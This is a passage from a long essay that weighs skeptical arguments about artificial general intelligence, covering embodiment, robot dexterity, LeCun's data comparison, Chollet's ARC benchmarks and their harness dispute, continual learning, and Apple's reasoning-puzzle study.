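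Systems that learn from examples avoid the problem of unstated rules. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, trained on 150,000 games between skilled players and then played against earlier versions of itself. Nobody had to write down what experts mean when they say a position has "good shape". Fjelland accepts that AlphaGo handles a kind of tacit knowledge.

The objection about relevance still applies in a different form. In 1992 Dreyfus argued that any set of examples can be generalized in many ways, and that a neural network would generalize as humans do only if it shared human needs and had something like a human body. Fjelland's example is a network that distinguished huskies from wolves with 90% accuracy by detecting snow in the background of the wolf pictures. The researchers who built it had picked such pictures deliberately to test a method for exposing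 this kind of mistake, but networks also learn misleading shortcuts when nobody intends it. Dreyfus did not foresee how much of the human sense of relevance a network can learn from text. A current language model can explain why goldenrod might matter to a horse race, though nobody gave it a rule about allergies.

### Fjelland on being in the world

Fjelland himself argues that AGI is impossible in principle because "computers are not in the world". He means the everyday world of human purposes and customs, which he contrasts with the idealized world of science. Go belongs to the idealized world because its rules are complete and nothing outside the game matters.

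He illustrates the difference with a story by the writer Theodore Roszak. A skilled psychiatrist treats a waiting room full of people who have nightmares and suicidal thoughts and believe that someone is watching them and means them harm. All of them get worse despite his efforts. The reader then learns that his office is in Buchenwald and that the patients are prisoners. Without that fact, no amount of detail about the patients' brains would explain their behavior. The story shows that understanding people takes context, but it doesn't show that the context has to come from living among them, since most people alive today know about concentration camps only from books, films and teachers.

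Fjelland also argues that computers cannot grasp causes because they cannot intervene in the world. Correlation is symmetric, unlike causation, and the usual way to tell them apart is to change one thing and see whether the other changes. But he also describes how researchers who could not run a decades-long trial of cigarettes compared the smoking habits of people with and without lung cancer. Finding causes that way is harder but possible. Computers can also intervene. A robot can push an object and record what happens, and a software agent can change a line of code and rerun the program.

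His evidence about conversation came from Mitsuku, a chatbot that won an annual contest for the most human-like program five times. He asked Mitsuku whose hand he would be holding if they shook hands. Mitsuku called the question dumb, could not explain why, and soon asked "Why do I exist?" But Mitsuku relied mainly on patterns and replies its developer wrote by hand, so its failure supports the old argument against building AI from such rules and is weak evidence about systems that learn. Current language models can answer the question and explain why it sounds silly.

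### Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman on new uses for things

A more recent argument comes from biology. *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) starts from affordances, a psychology term for what an object lets an agent do. A step affords climbing. A screwdriver is for screws, but it can also open a can of paint or wedge a door. An engine block can serve as a paperweight, hold wine bottles in its cylinders or crack coconuts with its corners.

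Roli and colleagues argue that nobody could list all the uses of an engine block in advance, and that one use does not follow logically from another. For example, knowing that the block makes a good paperweight doesn't let you deduce that it can crack coconuts. In their view, an algorithm works by deduction from a fixed stock of objects, properties and relations, so it can recombine what its designers put in but cannot discover a use that was not already implicit there. Organisms can discover such uses, they say, because they maintain and repair themselves and therefore have needs, which make some features of their surroundings matter to them. They conclude that organisms do things no computer program can do, and that AGI is impossible for any system equivalent to a Turing machine, with or without a robot body. They leave open that someone might build AGI out of living cells.

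They apply the argument to learning systems as well. They say a deep network finds correlations only among variables its designers chose, and improves only by a measure of success its designers supplied.

But the variables that designers choose can be very general. In a language model the variables are tokens, and a sequence of tokens can describe any use that a person can put into words, including uses nobody had thought of when the developers chose the vocabulary. Human beings also receive the world through a fixed set of nerve fibers. A program also doesn't need a list of an object's uses to find one. Roli and colleagues grant that a program could work out that an engine block can crack coconuts if it knew that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break brittle things and that coconuts are breakable. A system with broad knowledge of materials has such facts about millions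 of objects, even if nobody has thought about coconuts and engine blocks together.

Roli and colleagues also say that an AI agent's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, and that nothing it does comes from its own internal history. In a forum discussion of the paper, *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, a commenter replied that a language model's trained weights are such a history. This answers the claim about history but not the claim that AI lacks goals of its own. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, also argues that having goals of one's own depends on self-manufacture. Language models do not manufacture themselves, but an employee who works well toward goals set by somebody else is still intelligent, and most definitions of AGI require only that ability.

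The 2022 paper considers the objection that a sophisticated program might be indistinguishable in practice from a true agent, in which case the argument "may be of no practical importance". It replies that the biological account explains more about living things. That may be true, but it does not identify a task on which the program would fail, so the argument has little force against definitions of AGI based on performance.

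### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, a person sat at the board and moved the pieces for it. Getting a robot to clear a dinner table is still a research problem, although computers have done arithmetic faster than people since the 1940s.

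Moravec's explanation was that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made these abilities so efficient that people don't notice how much work they involve. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and people are not especially good at it.

Moravec's paradox describes what was hard for machines up to 1988, and some of those tasks have since become much easier. Recognizing objects in photographs and turning speech into text were both hard until networks had enough labeled examples to learn from. Manipulating objects may also become easier with enough data, in which case the shortage of data would be as important as evolution in explaining why it is still hard.

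### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks thinks the data needed to teach robots manual skill do not exist yet and that current projects are not collecting them. He criticizes companies such as Figure and Tesla for planning to train humanoid robots mainly on video of people doing chores. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he calls the belief that such robots will replace human manual workers within decades "pure fantasy thinking".

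His argument starts from three successes of machine learning: speech recognition, image labeling and language models. In each case, he says, engineers structured the input rather than feeding raw signals to the network. They cut speech into short frames and split it by frequency, with techniques from telephone engineering. They arranged pixels in a grid and used convolutional networks, whose design draws on studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. They split text into tokens and gave each one a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. All three also relied on older technology for recording sounds, pictures or words so that people elsewhere could take them in later. No such technology exists for touch, so nobody can record what a hand feels and play it back to another person.

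Brooks cites research that counted about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of one human hand, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Neuroscientists have identified about fifteen families of touch neurons, including some that detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip. Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anesthetized, she dropped matches, fumbled and took about four times as long.

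Video contains none of this. People can also steer a robot by remote control while a computer records the movements, but Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson points out that the operators get little or no sense of force or touch and can do little with the fingers beyond opening and closing them. He puts their precision at perhaps one to three centimeters, which is enough to fold towels. Brooks adds that robots may be learning the wrong thing, a direct mapping from current sensor readings to the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

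The argument's weaker claim is that success depends on preprocessing modeled on human senses. Later image networks work without convolution, and some speech systems learn from the raw sound wave, so the need for such engineering has shrunk as data have grown. The point about missing data is stronger, but a robot may not need recordings of human touch, because it can have pressure sensors and learn from its own attempts, including failed ones. The woman with numb fingertips did light the match, largely by sight and with no practice at working that way, though she was much faster when she could feel it.

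Brooks mentions an MIT research project in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand attached and guides the hand while its touch sensors record what happens. He calls this a step in the right direction but a long way from capturing human touch. His argument supports a near-term claim about robots. Brooks (2026) makes that claim in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, where he predicts that usable robot dexterity will still be "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036.

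### LeCun's comparison of a child and a language model

Yann LeCun argues that a system cannot learn a world model from text alone. A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. People know that a dropped bottle will fall and perhaps splash, and LeCun thinks they learned this by watching, because such things are rarely written down. He supports the claim with a calculation that he has presented in two versions.

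Yann LeCun has given two versions of a comparison between the text a language model trains on and the visual data a young child receives. In the earlier version, from Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, a language model trains on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, and a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours with about 20 megabytes a second passing through the optic nerves. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, breaks that rate down into two eyes, a million nerve fibers in each, and ten bytes a second per fiber. In the later version, quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, the rate is about one megabyte a second and the training text is 10¹⁴ bytes.

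| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Rate through the optic nerves | 20 MB per second | 1 MB per second |
| Child's waking time | 5.76 × 10⁷ seconds | 5.76 × 10⁷ seconds |
| Child's total | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 5.8 × 10¹³ bytes |
| Child's total ÷ training text | about 58 | about 0.6 |

The child's lead of more than fifty to one has disappeared. LeCun rounds the later total up to 10¹⁴ and calls the two amounts about the same, which is fair for an estimate this rough. The Next Web's headline, *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, still gives the child the lead, although the article reports the equal figures. The ratio fell by a factor of 100 because the estimate for the eyes fell by a factor of 20 and the estimate for text rose by a factor of 5. The comparison is weak evidence because it depends so much on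 these estimates.

Bytes are also a poor measure of how much a learner can learn. A recording of television static takes up a lot of storage, but a learner can learn nothing from it. Consecutive moments of vision are nearly identical, which is why software can compress video so greatly. LeCun replies, in Le's summary, that this redundancy is useful because a system can train itself by hiding part of a scene and predicting it from the rest. That is right, but the argument then depends on the kind of structure in video rather than the number of bytes. Counting words instead of bytes reverses the result. *AI Learning Efficiency* sets a deliberately high limit of about 105 million words on what a child hears in four years, and ten trillion tokens of training text contain about 70,000 times as many words.

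People born blind are a harder problem for the comparison, because they receive none of the visual data yet learn to speak and reason normally. In a 2019 study, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that adults blind from birth judged the meanings of verbs such as "sparkle" and "glance" much as sighted adults do. Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight at about the age of one, became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge and lectured on optics. LeCun can correctly answer that blind children still learn about space and objects through touch, hearing and movement. Their case therefore does not refute Dreyfus, but it does show that human intelligence does not require a huge amount of visual data.

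LeCun infers from the comparison that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. His claim concerns only one route to such intelligence, and it applies less directly to today's leading models, which also train on images. He replies that turning images into tokens and mixing them with text still misses most of what matters about the physical world. However, models have learned more physics from text than he expected, including the answer to his own question about what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table.

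His alternative is called JEPA, for joint embedding predictive architecture. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, a network trained to minimize the squared error in each pixel of the next video frame does best by predicting the average, which is a faint ball in both places. A JEPA system instead converts the visible and hidden parts of a video into two lists of numbers and learns to predict the second list from the first. It can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the position of each droplet in a splash. However, modern video generators also avoid the blurring that comes from averaging, by producing one sharp possibility at a time.

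### What robots and video models have managed

LeCun runs a company, AMI, that builds such models, and he says they can detect when something impossible happens on screen. The Next Web reports no figures for this, but LeCun and his former colleagues at Meta published results for an earlier JEPA model in 2025. They showed it pairs of videos, one of which broke a physical rule, for example by making an object vanish behind a screen, and measured which video the model predicted less accurately. This was the impossible video 98% of the time on one test but only about 62% to 66% on two others, where guessing would give 50%. On a harder test that Meta released in June 2025, most models scored close to chance and people were nearly perfect.

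Meta also trained a video model, V-JEPA 2, to control robots, using more than a million hours of internet video and then under 62 hours of robot recordings. The researchers tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that it had no data from, giving it pictures of the result they wanted. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. The system had learned something about the physical world by watching, as LeCun predicted, but moving a cup is much simpler than doing housework.

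In April 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested a wheeled, two-armed robot on putting dishes in the sink and laundry in a basket, in homes that were not in its training data. The robot often made good progress, though not reliably. With training data from about 100 locations, its model, π0.5, did nearly as well in new places as a model that had trained in those places. π0.5 was built on a model trained on text and images from the web, so the kind of system LeCun considers a dead end was a useful starting point for this robot.

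Holson listed fifteen chores that any eight-year-old can do, and Brooks cites the list as a challenge to humanoid robots. Physical Intelligence tried several of the chores in December 2025, using robots with two-jawed grippers and no sense of touch. After extra training on each chore, the robots succeeded in about half of their attempts, and the chores they managed included turning a key in a lock and washing a greasy pan. That is more than Brooks's argument would lead one to expect from vision alone. But the robots could not attempt the hardest laundry task, a dress shirt with a sleeve inside out, because the gripper did not fit into the sleeve.

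Scores on standardized tests are similar or lower. The winner of the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, which covers 50 long household chores in simulated homes, earned 26% of the available credit, even though the organizers supplied 10,000 human demonstrations and gave credit for partly finished chores. On RoboChallenge, where real robots do 30 tabletop tasks after training on examples of each, the leading model in January 2026 completed about 50%.

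Companies report better results on narrower factory work. Figure said in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant, but they were repeating a single task. Performance under changing conditions is a better test of generality. Waymo said its driverless taxis got through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals during a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025. But at some signals the cars sent requests for a human to confirm what to do, and there were so many requests at once that waiting taxis blocked intersections.

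These results mostly date from 2025, so the best robots can now do at least this much. The robots had some ability in unfamiliar places but were far less reliable than a person. That fits Brooks's prediction so far, but robots went from single rehearsed tasks to chores in strangers' homes in only a few years.

### Which forecasts depend on physical skill

Many definitions of AGI leave out physical work, so robots' clumsiness is no obstacle to meeting them. Examples are top-human-expert-dominating AI and the Hendrycks definition, whose ten domains include no manual skills. Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, clumsiness could be an obstacle, depending on whether "most economically valuable work" includes construction, nursing and cooking.

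Brooks's argument affects forecasts of full automation of labor, and of HLMI if "every task" includes physical ones. It applies directly to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate, which counts physical labor. An often-quoted question on the forecasting site Metaculus also requires a system that can assemble a detailed model car, so its forecast date depends partly on robotics. Metaculus's question about "weakly general" AI has no such requirement.

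Dreyfus, Fjelland and LeCun make a broader claim, that a system without experience of the physical world will also fall short at thinking. If they are right, forecasts of when AI will do office work and science are too early as well. Language models count against the strong version of this claim, since they have no bodies and now do a great deal of intellectual work that people once assumed required a body. LeCun's narrower view, that some kinds of planning and common sense need training on more than text, is unresolved. It gives no date for AGI, and AI companies can respond by training on video and robot data, as several already do.

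Even for physical work, the century claim goes well beyond what Brooks argues. He gives reasons to doubt that humanoid robots will match human hands within ten years, and perhaps within several decades. To make the same case for 2126, he would have to show that engineers will still lack good touch sensors and touch data after a hundred years of trying.

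## Learning from little data and learning on the job

Some skeptics argue that language models have poor sample efficiency, meaning that they need far more data or experience than people do to acquire a skill. A child hears only a tiny fraction of the words in a large model's training text, yet can pick up a simple card game in a few minutes. Skeptics also object that a language model stops learning when its training ends, whereas a new employee keeps improving for months.

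### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, built a theory of intelligence on this idea in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that AI researchers were wrong to measure intelligence by skill at tasks such as chess, Go or video games, because developers can reach any level of skill at a known task by programming in knowledge of it or adding training data.

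His example is a program that stores situations from a video game with a good response to each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations it could play any game well, although it can barely generalize. OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and learned only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

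We take skill at chess as a sign of intelligence in people because nobody is born knowing chess, so a good player must be good at learning. Chollet points out that this inference fails for a machine built to play chess. It also fails for a system with many skills, since developers could have built it for each one, and it might still be unable to do a task they had not foreseen.

He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its built-in knowledge and its experience into skill at new tasks. Leaving out the averaging over tasks and ways of teaching, his formula credits a system on each task with roughly:

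skill reached × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts learning, and generalization difficulty measures how much the test situations differ from those in training. If two systems with negligible priors reach the same skill, but one needs a thousand times as much experience, that one gets a thousandth of the credit.

A common objection is that people only seem to learn efficiently because most of their training happened during evolution. Chollet replies that evolution can encode very little knowledge in DNA, and only about features of the world that stay stable for a very long time. He accepts that people are born with a few assumptions, such as that objects persist and that some objects pursue goals.

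Another objection is that developers can afford inefficient training because they train a model once and can then copy it a million times. This is a good answer for skills whose training data somebody can collect in advance, but not for tasks nobody foresaw, which are the ones Chollet cares about.

### What the ARC puzzles test

Chollet's paper came with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of colored grids on average. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

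In one of the paper's tasks, a red shape moves toward a blue one until they touch. Suppose that in the first example pair the red shape starts three cells above the blue one and ends up resting on it. The rule "move red down three cells" fits. In the second pair the gap is five cells and red again stops at blue, so that rule fails, but "move red down until it touches blue" fits both pairs. In the third pair the red shape starts on the left and moves right, and now only "move red toward blue until they touch" fits all three. In the test grid the red shape might start on the right, which no example showed. The solver must choose the output grid's size and the color of every cell, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

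ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept this format but used rules with several interacting steps. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one of its tasks, compared with 30 seconds for the first version.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for each level depends on how many moves the AI takes compared with a fairly good human tester. If the tester finished a level in 10 moves and the AI took 100, the AI would score (10/100)², or 1%. But ARC Prize stops the AI after about five times the human number of moves, so any level it finishes earns roughly 4% or more. Later levels count for more. A total below 1% therefore means that a model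 failed to finish most levels, not that it finished them slowly.

ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### How the scores rose

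| Test | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | about 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | 30.16% (Claude Opus 5) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | September 2026 | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider's harness | September 2026 | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |

For years, making language models larger barely raised their scores on ARC-AGI-1. Scores rose sharply in late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 models began to work through a problem in text before answering. According to the ARC-AGI-3 paper, models that answer without first reasoning at length still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

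ARC Prize suspects that some of the later gains came from practice on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent millions of them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. When ARC Prize gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle as bare numbers, with no mention of ARC or of colors, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's color code. The 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 may therefore overstate how well models handle unfamiliar kinds of rules. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize kept 110 games private and deliberately made them different from the 25 public ones. That makes such practice less useful, though a company could still train on invented games of the same general type.

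Chollet said that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would represent real progress toward AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The best score on the standard harness then rose from under 1% to over 60% in less than six months.

### The dispute over the harness

GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model before Astra, had scored only 7.8% on the private games. Bigio and Sanders looked into why and found that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. (Sanders co-wrote the skeptical 2023 essay with Allyn-Feuer.) The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

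Bigio and Sanders changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarized the record when it grew too long (compaction). The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize used such a bare harness because of its early tests, in which a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Much of the intelligence in the successful runs had come from the people who designed the harness around games they had seen. OpenAI's two settings, by contrast, contain nothing about the games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that they are documented features that any developer can use. It adds that the two scores in a widely repeated comparison, Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, came from different harnesses.

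Human testers remember what they were thinking one move earlier, so the 99.9% score is the fairer measure of whether an AI system can learn an unfamiliar game. The 62.7% score is better for comparing models from different companies, because every model gets the same interface. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

With its provider's harness, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that could finish the games would need to explore far more than people do. It now says that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's rules.

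### What the scores leave open

ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, does not claim that Astra is AGI, and his formula gives one reason for caution. ARC-AGI-3 counts the moves a system makes inside a game, while the formula also counts everything the system knew beforehand. Astra learned the games efficiently, but only after training on far more data than any person needs to learn that well.

It also cost more than the human testers. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the three tests, finds that AI systems with similar accuracy can differ in cost efficiency by more than a factor of a thousand.

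*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach may tie general intelligence so closely to one class of puzzles that the benchmark measures only aptitude for those puzzles. This objection applies to both high and low scores. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that ARC might turn out to be solvable by shortcuts that don't require intelligence, as chess was. Nobody has shown that Astra used such a shortcut, but playing small games well is weak evidence that a system can learn a profession.

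On a podcast in June 2024, a few months before o1 came out, Chollet also called language models a dead end for AGI and said that OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years (Afifi-Sabet, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). He can fairly say he was right that larger models of the older kind would not solve ARC. But the systems that did solve it are still language models, with further training and more computation before each answer, so his broader claim now looks weak. By 2025 he expected AGI in about five years, so he is not one of the skeptics who think it unlikely within a century.

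### Why models do not learn on the job

*PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether models that do well on ARC-AGI-1 can reuse the rules they infer, points out that Chollet's "skill acquisition" happens within a single task. Continual learning, by contrast, is lasting improvement from experience after a system has been put to use. A model that masters a game on Monday normally starts from nothing on Tuesday, because its weights have not changed. What it learned was in its context window, the limited text it can consider at once, and is lost unless it was saved.

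The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that AI's inability to learn on the job is the main reason companies have not replaced more office workers with it. He had spent about a hundred hours building tools that used language models to edit transcripts and pick out clips, and he found the models passable at these tasks but unable to improve. He wrote that human employees are useful largely because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small efficiencies as they practice.

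He compared using a language model to an odd way of teaching the saxophone. A student tries once, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play. This wouldn't work, however good the notes were.

Patel thinks the problem is solvable. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would be able to learn any office job as easily as a person does, while doing the work. He also expects the solution to have large effects, because copies of one model working in many jobs could pool what each learned.

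Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, took a similar view when Patel interviewed him that October. He said you can't just tell a model something and have it remember, and he thought this and other defects would take about a decade to fix. The episode was titled as a forecast about AGI, but Karpathy was talking about AI agents that could work like an employee. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that AI still lacked continual learning, long-term planning and consistency. He has nonetheless given AGI about an even chance of arriving by 2030.

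"A Definition of AGI", by Hendrycks and colleagues, scores AI systems on ten domains, each worth 10% of the total. One is long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and still have it in a later session. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0% on it, and a system with no lasting memory cannot score above 90% in total. Hendrycks and colleagues treat very long context windows as a workaround that hides the gap.

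An employer might not care whether the memory is in the weights or in a file, as long as the system does the work. If AGI is defined by economic value, continual learning is necessary only for jobs where the workarounds fail.

### The argument for a chance below 0.1% by 2032

In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bouchard (2025) argues that general intelligence means learning quickly from little data. Because current systems learn so slowly, Bouchard puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000.

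The main example is AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached the top league in the strategy game StarCraft II. It first imitated human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard generously assumes that a professional player has spent 16 hours a day on the game from birth to age 35, or about 23 years in total. Even so, AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much practice.

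Bouchard argues that companies cannot make up the difference with more data and computing power. The essay cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that scaling up language models' reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) by as much again as companies already have would take five times the world's annual electricity. For many skills, the data also do not exist. For example, hardly any recordings of psychotherapy sessions are available because they are private. A system that needs thousands of times more data than a person will also always be behind if the world changes.

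In a long argument in the comments, David Mathers, who works at the Forecasting Research Institute, agreed that AGI by 2030 is very unlikely but objected to the extreme confidence. He cited a survey by the institute in which experts gave a median answer of 23% for a scenario of very rapid progress by 2030. Bouchard replied that the survey had asked what share of the panel would choose that scenario as the best match out of three, which is hard to read as a probability. This is a fair criticism of the 23%, but it does not affect Mathers's other point. Nobody knows how much computing power AGI would need, or how far better algorithms could reduce it, so a limit on one kind of scaling does not show that AGI is out of reach.

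A commenter, Matrice, said well-known forecasts of early AGI already list continual learning as a missing breakthrough. Bouchard answered that a system could learn continually and still learn far too slowly. That is correct, so sample efficiency and continual learning need separate evidence.

The number also conflicts with a footnote in the essay, where Bouchard writes that we have no idea when researchers will solve learning from video. If we have no idea, we can't be almost certain that it won't happen within seven years. If AGI needed five advances, each with a 25% chance of arriving by 2032, the chance of getting all five would be about 0.1%, but only if they were independent. A single better learning method might provide several of them.

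The StarCraft comparison has also become less relevant. AlphaStar dates from 2019 and started with no general knowledge, whereas Astra had such knowledge and learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people did. Slow training evidently does not rule out fast learning afterwards, at least in small, simple worlds.

Even if every step were sound, the essay would support only the near-term claim and the route claim. Bouchard acknowledges that nobody knows whether the missing knowledge will come soon or take much longer than a hundred years. To support the century claim, the essay would have to give a reason to expect the longer wait.

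### Ways for a model to keep learning

One reply to Patel is that models do learn inside the context window. Bigio and Sanders's experiment measured how much this can matter, because the model's weights were the same in both conditions and only its memory of the session differed. Patel accepts that models can learn a lot during a session, but he objects that they lose what they learned when it ends, and that a summary preserves only part of it.

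Notes and files last longer. On the standard harness, Astra used its own shorthand to record where objects were and which controls moved them. In another setup, where it could also write and run code, it built a small library for a maze game. It began with a program for finding routes, then added one for fighting guards and another for predicting patrols. Something similar could work in many office jobs, which already depend on written procedures. It works less well for the tacit skills that Dreyfus described, since a model can record only what it can put into words or code.

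Developers can also change the weights. The simplest way is to collect records of how people use a model and train the next version on them, but that version comes months later and is the same for every customer. A faster method, test-time training, adjusts the weights for each problem before the model answers. On an ARC puzzle, the program rotates and recolors the example grids to get more examples, then briefly trains the model on those. Teams using this method reached 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in the 2024 competition and, with a very small model, 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. But they normally discard the changes after each puzzle, so what the model learns from one puzzle doesn't carry over to the next.

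Keeping the changes is harder because of catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new tends to make it worse at what it learned before. In 2025, researchers at MIT had a model write its own study notes on a passage and then train on them. Its accuracy on questions about the passage, without access to the text, rose from 33.5% to 47%. As it trained on more passages one after another, its accuracy on questions about the earlier ones fell.

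A method published in January 2026 by Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reduces how much a model loses of its earlier abilities when it learns something new. They show the model a worked example in its context window and record how it answers. They then train the same model to answer that way without the example, which moves what it learned from the context into the weights. The model scored about 70% on science questions, against 66% with ordinary training on the same examples, and kept nearly all of its earlier abilities. It also learned three skills in a row without losing the previous ones. The method took about two and a half times as much computation and did little for small models, which are poor at learning from context. Learning three skills from prepared examples is still far from what an employee does in the first year of a job, when most lessons come from unplanned mistakes and nobody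 provides the right answer.

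## Reasoning, planning and reliability over long tasks

A system that learned on the job would still be of limited use if it failed at every long task. Several skeptics say that language models do fail at long tasks. Some argue that the models repeat reasoning from their training text and cannot reason for themselves, and others argue that small errors accumulate as a task gets longer. Most of these arguments support the route claim, though one, a theorem about made-up facts, seems closer to an impossibility claim.

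### Apple's puzzles

In the best-known test of this kind, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time (*The Illusion of Thinking*, June 2025). Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their working at length before they answer.

One was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the top *n* − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the *n* − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. That is 31 moves for 5 disks, 1,023 for 10 and 32,767 for 15.

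In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces in a row have to swap sides. In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver must rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The researchers ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 with versions of the same models that answer without reasoning first, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary versions did at least as well as the reasoning versions. The reasoning versions did better on harder puzzles, but beyond a certain size neither solved any. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks, which take 127 and 255 moves.

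Length alone did not explain the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost every time but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model's accuracy collapsed, the model began to write less reasoning, although it had plenty of its 64,000-token allowance left. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, so the model only had to carry it out, accuracy collapsed at about the same size. They concluded that current approaches may be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

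### The replies to Apple

Alex Lawsen answered Apple's paper within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he says Claude Opus mostly wrote. He calculated that listing the moves takes about 10 tokens each, so a full solution for 15 disks would take some 330,000 tokens, five times the limit. He also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, yet Apple had scored the models as failing those puzzles. Both criticisms were correct, and Apple's revised version leaves out the impossible crossings and any tower above 12 disks.

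Neither mistake explains the collapse. A solution for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen recognized this and suggested that the models had cut their answers short rather than run out of tokens, since one had written that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. But stopping early would leave the list of moves incomplete, whereas Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves, typically around move 40 of the 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) later retested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models on the same puzzle and found no answers cut short. The three-pair crossing also has a short solution.

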